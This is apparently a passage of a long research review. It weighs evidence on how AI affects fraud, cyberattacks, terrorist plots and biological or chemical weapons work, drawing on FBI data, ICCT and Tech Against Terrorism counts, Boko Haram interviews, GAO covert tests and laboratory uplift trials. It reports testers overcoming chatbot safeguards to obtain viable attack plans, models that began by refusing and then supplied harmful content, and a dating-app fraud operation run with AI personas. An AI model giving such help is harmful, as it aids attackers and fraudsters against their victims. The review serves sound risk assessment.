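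| Type of crime | AI-related losses, 2025 | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $0 | $32 million | 0% |

Business email compromise is fraud in which a criminal poses as, for example, a company's chief executive and asks for a payment. The zero for ransomware is weak evidence of how often its makers use AI, because a victim may notice a strange voice or an unnatural video but cannot tell who or what wrote the program that locked the files. The count is more likely to include AI that victims encounter directly than AI that criminals use behind the scenes.

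The average loss was about $40,000 for AI-related complaints and $20,700 for all complaints. Investment fraud, the costliest of the common scams, makes up a much larger share of AI-related complaints than of all complaints, so the gap does not show that AI doubles what a fraudster makes. Among investment frauds alone, the average loss was about $145,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. For romance scams, it was lower when the complaint mentioned AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall.

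There is no earlier count of AI-related cases to compare with, but the FBI's totals go back many years. Reported losses grew by 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and by 21, 33 and 26 per cent in the next three years. In dollars, the last two increases were the largest since the series began. These figures don't show a sudden jump caused by AI, but losses might still have grown more slowly without it.

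The FBI's description of how fraudsters use AI fits the other evidence better than the FBI's totals do. It reports that investment scammers can use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, a different one for each prospective victim. Europol also reports that fraudsters use AI to tailor their approach, and the dating-app studio used it in much the same way.

### Attack and defence

Defenders can also use AI, so more capable attackers will not necessarily carry out more successful attacks. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, as able to find and exploit software flaws almost as well as the best human researchers. A software company with such a model could look for flaws in its products before releasing them. The company has the source code, which attackers often lack, and one repair protects every customer who installs it.

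Many customers don't install fixes promptly, though. The attackers in Anthropic's cases mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and equipment that nobody had updated. Finding new flaws faster would not have stopped them. The victims needed routine maintenance, which AI agents could also do for defenders if somebody assigned them the work.

Attackers have the advantage of speed at present. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the intruders went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a security team that reviewed its alerts the next morning would have been too late. Defenders have also slowed attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which attackers then have to replace. Anthropic argues that AI makes the tools so easy to replace that, "at least in theory", this no longer slows attackers much.

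AI also gives criminals new targets. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a statement about the forum study, the researchers advise industry not to panic yet about criminals using AI. They see a more immediate danger in companies and the public adopting badly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little skill. The attempt on thirty AI companies in four days supports that concern.

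Fraud is harder to defend against because no software patch can make people less trusting. Individually, the dating-app conversations looked like ordinary role-play, and the model stayed in character in nearly all of those Anthropic sampled. Police can still interrupt a fraud before the victim has sent all their money. The FBI credits one operation against cryptocurrency investment scams with preventing more than $500 million in losses since 2024, but Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to those scams in 2025.

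Large software companies may well end up better off, since they have the staff and money to use AI on their own code. Small organisations are less likely to keep up, and individual fraud victims are even less likely to.

### Which barriers have fallen

The shortage of labour is the barrier that has fallen the most, and this changes which targets are worth attacking. Suppose a break-in at a small firm takes $5,000 worth of work and brings in $20,000 one time in ten. The criminal loses $3,000 per attempt on average, so he leaves small firms alone. If AI agents cut the cost to $500, he gains $1,500 per attempt on average, even though his skill and success rate are unchanged. Anthropic expects this kind of change to lead criminals to attack targets that used to be unprofitable.

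Criminals' poor writing and limited command of the victim's language now protect people much less than they did. Criminals who already have some programming skill now need less of it. There is less evidence that AI helps complete beginners. They gained little up to the end of 2025, and although less skilled users have since attempted more ambitious work, most of the best-documented successes of 2026 came from skilled people.

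AI has lowered other barriers less. The dating-app studio still hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to take video calls and make the apps seem authentic. Criminals also still have to turn stolen data into money without being caught. Using a hosted model can expose them, as it did in all of Anthropic's cases, though some of the attackers hid for a while by using access stolen from legitimate customers.

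AI could also increase computer crime without making it easier to commit. During 2025, forum members grew more worried about losing legitimate programming work to AI. Hughes and colleagues think that mass layoffs could push skilled developers towards fraud and hacking, and that this may turn out to be AI's most important effect on cybercrime.

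## Evidence from terrorist plots and armed groups

There is much less data on terrorism than on fraud. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) records 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, including attacks that failed or that police prevented. AI's effect is unlikely to show up in totals that small. Researchers instead study individual plots, interview former fighters, and test how AI models respond to requests for help with an attack.

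### Plots by people who used chatbots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* in October 2026. The paper, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, counts at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, and analyses twelve violent ones. It focuses on attack planning and leaves out propaganda, which many militants already produce with AI. The paper counts a plot if somebody used a chatbot for it, so the total measures how often plotters use AI, not what they gained from it.

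Plotters seem to use chatbots mostly for information and advice. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes people using AI to learn about methods, visualise a plan and refine it. The deadliest recent example may be the explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. According to the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). US investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had also asked a chatbot about explosives. But a chatbot could not have sent him the material for the bomb, and prosecutors said that another man had sent much of it.

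AI played a different role in other cases. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. He didn't need technical help to carry a crossbow, so if the chatbot mattered, it was probably by encouraging him. Before the Islamic State-inspired truck attack on a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, the attacker scouted the area with smart glasses, as Broekaert and Clarke recount. He could have filmed the same streets with a phone.

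ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with the help of Anthropic's model, and that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. None of these accounts shows that an attack succeeded because of AI or would have been less deadly without it.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 public cases in the organisation's incident tracker in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The count is higher than ICCT's partly because the tracker covers mass violence as well as terrorism and extremism. The death figure covers attacks in which AI played some part. If an attacker asked a chatbot one question and then killed ten people in a way he had already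 chosen, all ten deaths could be counted.

We should expect some terrorists to use chatbots even if AI is useless for terrorism, just as most of them use maps and phones. If, say, 40 per cent of the young men in a country use a chatbot every week, about 40 per cent of young male plotters should too. The surge that Broekaert and Webber found in 2025 could come partly from the general spread of AI and partly from investigators learning to look for it.

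The known cases are also unrepresentative. Police usually learn about a chatbot conversation from a suspect's devices or from the company that runs the model, so the cases lean towards people who used hosted models and came to police attention. Even in these cases, police may release little information. When police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, they alleged that the suspect had used AI in "the potential planning of an attack" but did not release details of the case. Without seeing the conversation, outsiders cannot tell whether the model gave useful instructions, repeated common knowledge or refused.

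### What former Boko Haram members describe

An armed group can learn from AI in a way a lone attacker can't, because it fights repeatedly and can compare one attack with the next. The best evidence comes from north-eastern Nigeria. Between summer 2025 and early 2026, Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews there with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has split into two rival factions. One faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, belongs to the Islamic State's international network.

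Her interviewees said that both factions used AI before, during and after operations. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, a US security magazine's account of the study, lists the main uses as help with weapons and explosives, tactical planning, operational security and reviews of past attacks. The fighters named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. "It is like a human robot!" one of them said, according to ADF Magazine.

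They also described how the groups organised their use of these tools. Foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions then set up specialist teams. *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that each team had five to 20 members. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or a team member, who put them to a model and sent back the answer. Models sometimes refused, but former members described the refusals as manageable.

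This arrangement makes the group's use of AI harder to disrupt because it doesn't depend on one enthusiast. It also lets a faction adopt AI despite low internet access, since one connected team can answer everyone's questions. Only about 13 per cent of people in Chad, one of the countries where Boko Haram operates, used the internet in 2025.

The former members believed that AI had helped the group, citing more powerful explosives and better coordination between small units. One recalled an operation in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and said they had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Military manuals have contained such advice for generations, but the group had been fighting for many years without applying it. A commander may find it easier to learn from a tool that answers his questions about his last battle than from a manual.

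Juelich's study describes simultaneous improvements in several of Boko Haram's activities, from recruitment to secure communication. Together, these allowed coordinated drone attacks at several sites that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone", as ASIS International quotes the study. This fits the chain model, in which small gains at many stages multiply. The passage is the closest the study comes to claiming that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. But the study doesn't make that claim, and it doesn't measure how much of each gain came from AI.

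The biggest difficulty is that the foreign trainers brought laptops, contacts and presumably their own experience of war at about the same time as they brought AI. If attacks improved afterwards, the former fighters might credit the chatbot with what the trainers had taught them or what the group had learned from its defeats. Because access was restricted, some interviewees may also have known about AI's advice only from their commanders, who would have had a reason to attribute an unpopular plan to AI if that made their men more likely to accept it.

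Memory adds more uncertainty, because most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024 and participants were often describing events from one or two years earlier. They could probably remember reliably that a team with laptops existed, especially when members of rival factions gave similar accounts, but they would find it much harder to judge whether one piece of advice had made an explosion bigger. Juelich interviewed many participants more than once and so had a chance to check their stories, but a sample of 27 people from one unusually adaptable movement isn't enough to establish how common such practices are elsewhere. Juelich infers that the Islamic State has probably trained its other affiliates too, because it shares technical skills across its network.

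AI companies told the New York Times in July 2026 that their safeguards had improved significantly, according to ASIS International. The models have also become much more capable since 2024, so a group that got past today's safeguards could receive better advice than Boko Haram did. Some former Boko Haram members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI remained conventional.

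### What the models provide when somebody asks

The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) describes covert tests the agency ran on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Staff randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. In under 12 hours, each platform produced information that could be used to carry out an attack, including targets, locations, timing and methods. The requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but the testers overcame them.

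GAO checked the results through research, surveillance of the proposed locations and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, and judged the plans feasible. These checks make its test more informative than one that ends when a model produces alarming output. Nobody bought the materials or tried to build anything, so the tests cover only the planning stage of an attack.

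GAO acknowledges in its summary that the information "wasn't new", but the agency was impressed that the platforms had assembled it into viable plans within hours, instead of the weeks or months it might otherwise have taken. That comparison is a judgement, because all four tests used AI and no team attempted the same task with only a search engine. GAO also cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its testers were professional investigators, and a frightened or confused nineteen-year-old might have taken longer or given up.

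The agency ran the test only once on each platform and did not disclose which platform produced which plan. Four successes in four attempts are enough to refute a claim that these safeguards reliably stop a determined user, but too few to rank the companies or estimate how often an attempt would succeed. Even if each attempt had only a 50 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed about one time in 16. The companies told GAO that they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the tests.

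In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a benchmark that tested 27 models on almost 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorist uses. It judged that about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what he could easily find with a web search. The models refused fully in 57 per cent of responses, and in 15 per cent they began by refusing but then supplied the content anyway. DW, the German broadcaster, gives slightly different figures of more than 2,300 requests and 32 per cent usable answers.

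Tech Against Terrorism found that a third of the *responses* were helpful, but ICCT reports this as a third of the *models* giving helpful answers. The difference matters because the models varied so much. Claude and Falcon3 ranked as the safest, while two open-weight models with their safety training removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, most of the responses that weren't full refusals came from the other 25 models, and leaving out the two modified models would lower the share of such responses from 43 per cent to about 39 per cent.

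Models refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about some other weapons. Developers seem to have trained their models hardest against the most obvious threats. Because many terrorists choose simple weapons, the average refusal rate across all subjects may poorly reflect protection against the most likely attacks.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its result a conservative floor, because it asked single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 uses it had identified. An attacker who keeps a conversation going might get more. But the benchmark did not involve people trying to plan anything, so its "usable uplift" is an assessment of text, not of people's performance. A correct answer may be useless to someone who can't recognise that it is correct or can't get the material it requires. The organisation also warns against treating a refusal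 rate as a safety rating.

Newer results don't suggest that the problem has gone away. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test. That share depends on where the organisation sets the pass mark, so it can't be compared directly with July's figure for usable answers.

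### The sceptics' case

Many terrorism researchers expected AI to matter less than this. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, described adoption as relatively slow and found that groups had experimented with AI mainly to improve what they already did. Byman and Subrahmanian's CSIS brief approvingly quotes the complaint that many warnings about AI and terrorism rest on imagined disasters, with little evidence of what terrorists have done with it.

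Their scepticism draws on history. Terrorists took up newspapers, television and social media early because they want an audience, but for attacks they have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and already at hand. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, though Barack Obama warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda might strike with a few keystrokes. Tony Blair had warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the years after those speeches, many attackers turned to knives and vehicles.

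Sceptics also argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without giving them new capabilities. Plotters have long been able to study a target from home with maps, photographs and official websites. A chatbot can do the reading faster, but it sometimes invents facts, a serious drawback for someone with only one chance. On this view, AI can't easily produce recruits either, because people usually become terrorists through contact with other people, and AI-written propaganda has to compete for attention with everyone else's AI-written material.

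A security service that assigns officers to imagined AI plots has fewer left for ordinary ones. Each warning can also make the next seem more plausible, and public alarm can grow until governments adopt measures that do more harm than the threat.

Much of this case was made before Juelich's study came out in July 2026, and the claim of slow adoption has become harder to defend since then. Specialist teams, paid subscriptions and foreign instructors suggest more than occasional experiments. Wells and others relied largely on what terrorists did online, where they could easily see propaganda but not a commander's private questions. Each plot that ICCT and Tech Against Terrorism have added to their lists has also weakened the objection that there is a lack of demonstrated use.

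The claim that AI brings efficiency more than new capability has held up better. GAO's testers obtained plans made of existing information, and Juelich's interviewees described better versions of attacks that Boko Haram was already carrying out. Europol found that most attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 involved lone actors or small groups using relatively simple methods. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 official reports by security services in 23 EU countries and concluded that the threat was persistent "rather than fundamentally transformed". Most of those reports came out in 2025, however, before the latest models and the research findings from 2026.

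Attack totals give the sceptics some further support. The number of attacks in the EU fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, while arrests for terrorism offences rose from 449 to 486, according to ASIS International. But left-wing and anarchist militants in Italy carried out 11 of the 45 attacks, and with numbers this small, one active group in one country can change the trend. The fall is evidence against a sudden wave of AI-enabled terrorism in Europe, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

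### Why efficiency can still cost lives

AI that makes a plotter more efficient without giving him new capabilities can still make his plot harder to stop, because there is less time to discover it. Suppose he needs three months to plan an attack and two months to prepare it, with a 20 per cent chance of being discovered each month. His chance of getting through all five months is about 33 per cent. If AI reduces the planning to a day, his chance rises to about 64 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because reading at home is less conspicuous than buying materials or recruiting helpers, which AI does little to speed up.

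Small improvements also add up when a group attacks often. The conflict with Boko Haram has killed roughly 2,000 people a year on average since the movement emerged in the early 2000s. If AI made that war 5 per cent deadlier, it would kill about 100 more people a year, which is more than all the deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker. The true effect is unknown and could be zero. Still, the example suggests that researchers who concentrate on lone attackers in the West, where court records are available, may be studying the wrong cases.

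Armed groups are better placed to benefit from AI because they have already overcome most of the barriers other than knowledge. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that easier access to knowledge leads to more successful catastrophic attacks only if attackers can also overcome the material and organisational barriers. The same reasoning applies to conventional attacks. Boko Haram has weapons, money, territory and experienced fighters, so it can use good advice immediately. An aggrieved teenager using a chatbot has none of these, and may also lose his nerve or tell a friend about the plan. The paper adds that regional wars enlarge the pool of radicalised people with combat experience, who would know what to ask an AI.

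Dependence on local people for recruits and shelter also restrains many armed groups. AI doesn't obviously weaken that restraint, but it could do so indirectly by letting a group fight with fewer recruits. The former Boko Haram members' accounts are too general to test this.

### The missing comparison

No source compares plots that involved AI with similar plots that didn't. ICCT and Tech Against Terrorism collect cases that involved AI, Juelich asked about a movement that had adopted it, and GAO tested only AI platforms. These sources can show that terrorists use AI or that a model will help them, but to tell whether AI changes the result, we would need to know how comparable people did without it.

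Comparing how often authorities foil plots with and without AI could mislead if the plotters differ in age. Between 2022 and 2025, authorities foiled 97 per cent of plots involving minors but 68 per cent of those by adults alone, according to NDTV's account of the Global Terrorism Index. Suppose that eight of twelve AI-assisted plots involved minors, perhaps because teenagers are quicker to use chatbots. Authorities would then foil about 87 per cent of the twelve on average, even if AI made no difference. An analyst who compared this with the 68 per cent for adults might wrongly conclude that AI makes terrorists easier to catch. Differences in ideology, country and choice of weapon could distort the comparison in the same way.

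A fair study would start with every known plot in several countries, record whether the plotters used AI, a search engine or neither, and compare plotters of similar age and experience. It would need far more cases than researchers now have. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of plots foiled from 68 to 58 per cent, it would need about 360 plots with AI and 360 without. Even detecting a fall to 48 per cent would take about 90 of each.

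Experiments could provide an answer sooner for the planning stage. Volunteers could plan a harmless but complicated operation, such as moving supplies across a city on a small budget, with half using only a search engine and half also using a chatbot. Experts would mark the plans without knowing which tools each volunteer had used. Such a trial would measure the time saved, which GAO estimated at weeks or months, but it couldn't show how many people with a viable plan would go on to carry it out.

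## Evidence on biological and chemical weapons

Researchers in biology have run several experiments comparing people who have AI with people who don't, which the study of terrorism lacks. The experiments use safe stand-in tasks because there have been too few real attempts at biological or chemical weapons to learn much from. Most of those attempts failed, and the reasons they failed suggest where AI might have helped.

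### Why past programmes failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had better resources for making biological and chemical weapons than any other terrorist group. In the early 1990s it had trained scientists, hundreds of millions of dollars, its own buildings, and companies that could buy equipment. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands, which was far less harm than its leader wanted.

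Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security. They trace much of the failure to how the sect worked. Members' obedience let its guru, Shoko Asahara, start and fund a weapons programme without objection, but it also distorted the work, because few people would tell him that it was going badly. The sect gave important jobs to trusted insiders, and secrecy cut them off from outside advice. It also rushed the 1995 attack because it expected a police raid.

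Al-Qaeda got less far. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote in 1999 that its leaders had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because their enemies kept warning that such weapons were easy to make. The group set aside a few thousand dollars for the work and relied on a handful of recruits with scientific training, whom it kept apart for security. The American-led invasion of Afghanistan ended the work about two years later.

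State programmes have had similar trouble. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the necessary skill belongs to teams, which build it over years by working side by side and discussing what went wrong. Secrecy and bad management disrupt that process, even in a programme with plenty of money and scientists.

An AI model could have eased one of these problems. A secretive group can get advice from it without recruiting or trusting another person, and it might have pointed out mistakes that Aum's own people missed. But it couldn't have made Asahara listen to bad news or kept the police away. Danzig and colleagues also warn against taking too much comfort from Aum's failures, since the sect kept trying and its chemical programme eventually killed people.

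### The largest laboratory trial

The first controlled studies tested planning and involved no laboratory work. In a 2024 OpenAI study of 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a slight, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet on questions about creating a biological threat, and RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model, as Chan and colleagues recount.

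Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three core tasks together stand in for the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

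Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They had a goal for each task, an equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of which were irrelevant, and they could try as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four (*P* = 0.759).

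Too few people finished in either group for the trial to show that AI was useless. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, AI would raise a novice's chance of completing the core tasks from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance if it tripled them.

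The intermediate results show more sign that AI helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. On the task where AI seemed to help most, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without it (*P* = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The gap on that task was wider and statistically significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the people who stayed may differ from those who left.

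Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks for a more sensitive estimate and found that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after the planned ones, so it deserves less weight. On this estimate, AI may have hindered novices somewhat or more than doubled their success rate, but the models of mid-2025 are very unlikely to have improved it fivefold, which was Vaccaro and colleagues' example of an effect worth worrying about.

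Most experts had expected more participants to succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 people before the results came out: 30 with a strong record in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12 per cent would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but large enough to contradict these forecasts.

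The same forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after they saw the results. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, the median rose to 0.7 per cent. The forecasters evidently think that a novice's laboratory skill matters, but that a catastrophe also depends on much else.

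The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. It was harder in that they couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. Someone with a year and a strong motive might learn to get more out of the same models.

### What novices can do on a computer

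AI made much more difference when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, did longer tasks either with AI or with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

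Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is actually a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is between three and four times as high. That is a big improvement, but novices with AI still got about five in six of these very hard problems wrong.

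Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On one virology test, they scored 28 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for experts and 5 per cent for novices without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI, so the result doesn't show whether they would outscore the novices if they had it too.

On many tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one test, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices who used AI scored 25 per cent. The novices had access to better answers than the ones they gave. If models keep improving, novices could do better by interfering less, without becoming more skilled.

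AI did not improve scores on one long virology task, in which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. People with AI scored 53 per cent and people without it scored 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helps with such tasks mainly by finding the right source, so providing the paper removed that advantage. If they are right, AI helps least when a would-be attacker already has good documents.

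### Why the two results differ

Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better technology doesn't explain the difference. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which in a laboratory includes handling equipment and seeing when something has gone wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what the work looks like. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

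*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory designed to measure this kind of skill. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure that is common in biological research. Three of the five who had ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. This is weak evidence that AI can pass on practical skill, because with ten people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

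The pilot's most useful finding came from watching volunteers try to follow a model's instructions. In an early version of the study, a model that could see and speak repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The model the researchers finally chose seemed to fix this problem, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that instructions can be correct in the abstract and still fail when a beginner can't match them to the objects in front of him.

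Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the evidence. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the task that experts had expected to depend most on hands-on skill was the easiest of the core tasks and the one where AI helped most. The models did badly on a task that required careful analysis on paper. People with AI asked for their materials sooner, but the models often gave wrong answers, so these people were no more likely to ask for the right materials.

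Such mistakes are hard for a novice to catch. Zhang and colleagues found that when people with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. An error that would lose one mark in a quiz can waste a week in a laboratory, and the novice may not know which of his many decisions caused the failure.

How long the gap will last depends on which explanation matters more. Better models make fewer factual mistakes, so any protection that came from those mistakes has probably shrunk since 2025. Protection that comes from novices' lack of laboratory skill should last longer. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis that argues people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier and found that current models can give accurate guidance through demanding laboratory work. This seriously challenges the reassuring view, but the novices in these studies often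 failed to use accurate guidance.

### Newer models and trained users

The best laboratory evidence is about models that are now several generations old. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of tasks combining biology and programming, leading AI agents matched or outperformed human experts. One OpenAI model also wrote a program that correctly ran a procedure on a laboratory robot. An agent of this kind avoids both weaknesses of the novices in the trials. It doesn't need a person to pick out its best answers, and it doesn't rely on a person's manual skill for work the robot can do.

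The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues nevertheless expect slow change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that a repeat of the trial would find 7 per cent of novices succeeding with AI in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. They had overestimated AI the first time and may have overcorrected. Repeating the trial would settle the matter fairly cheaply, as the original cost $1.9 million, according to a METR author who thinks finding capable people to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

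There is less evidence about trained biologists, even though they should be the first to benefit. Chan and colleagues describe junior researchers who used an AI system to plan and complete successful gene-editing experiments, but this doesn't show how they would have done without it. No public trial seems to have compared trained people with and without AI in a working laboratory.

### How companies judge their own models

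Companies can't wait for a full trial before each release, so they rely on shorter tests. Until recently, even small trials with people were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, credited only Anthropic with comparing people with and without its model. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

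Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons: CB-1, the lower, covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon. Each threshold triggers stricter safeguards.

In its September 2026 system card (a safety report released with a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, as it did with the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic explains that tests clearly put its 2025 models below the level where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user, that the evidence for current models is less certain, and that it tightened its safeguards as a precaution. The classification doesn't mean that anyone has shown a novice building a weapon with Claude's help.

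Anthropic has not judged any of its models to be over the higher threshold, but it has become less sure. It called its decision on Claude Mythos 5, released earlier in 2026, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model below the threshold can therefore still give substantial help to the people most able to use it.

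In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results. Teams, some of them experts, used the model on demanding research problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two exercises, 27 said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at telling which ideas were new and which details mattered.

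Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed it. The results improve a little with each model, and he doubts that these tests would give advance warning of the model that overcomes the remaining weaknesses.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the same decision for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, raises a related problem. Most of Anthropic's case rests on the model's failure to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice when people work with it. The exercises that test for this failure are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat. Anthropic is also relying on a weakness that it is presumably trying to fix, since legitimate scientists want better judgement from a model too.

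Anthropic also judges its own product against a standard it writes. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the recent changes to the company's policy. Such a change can be justified, for example if the old wording proved vague. But when the model and the standard both change, outsiders find it harder to tell whether the danger has grown.

### Scientists who used Claude

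Tests show what a model could do, and Anthropic's September 2026 report adds some evidence of what people have asked for. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. They were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It says that, to its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before.

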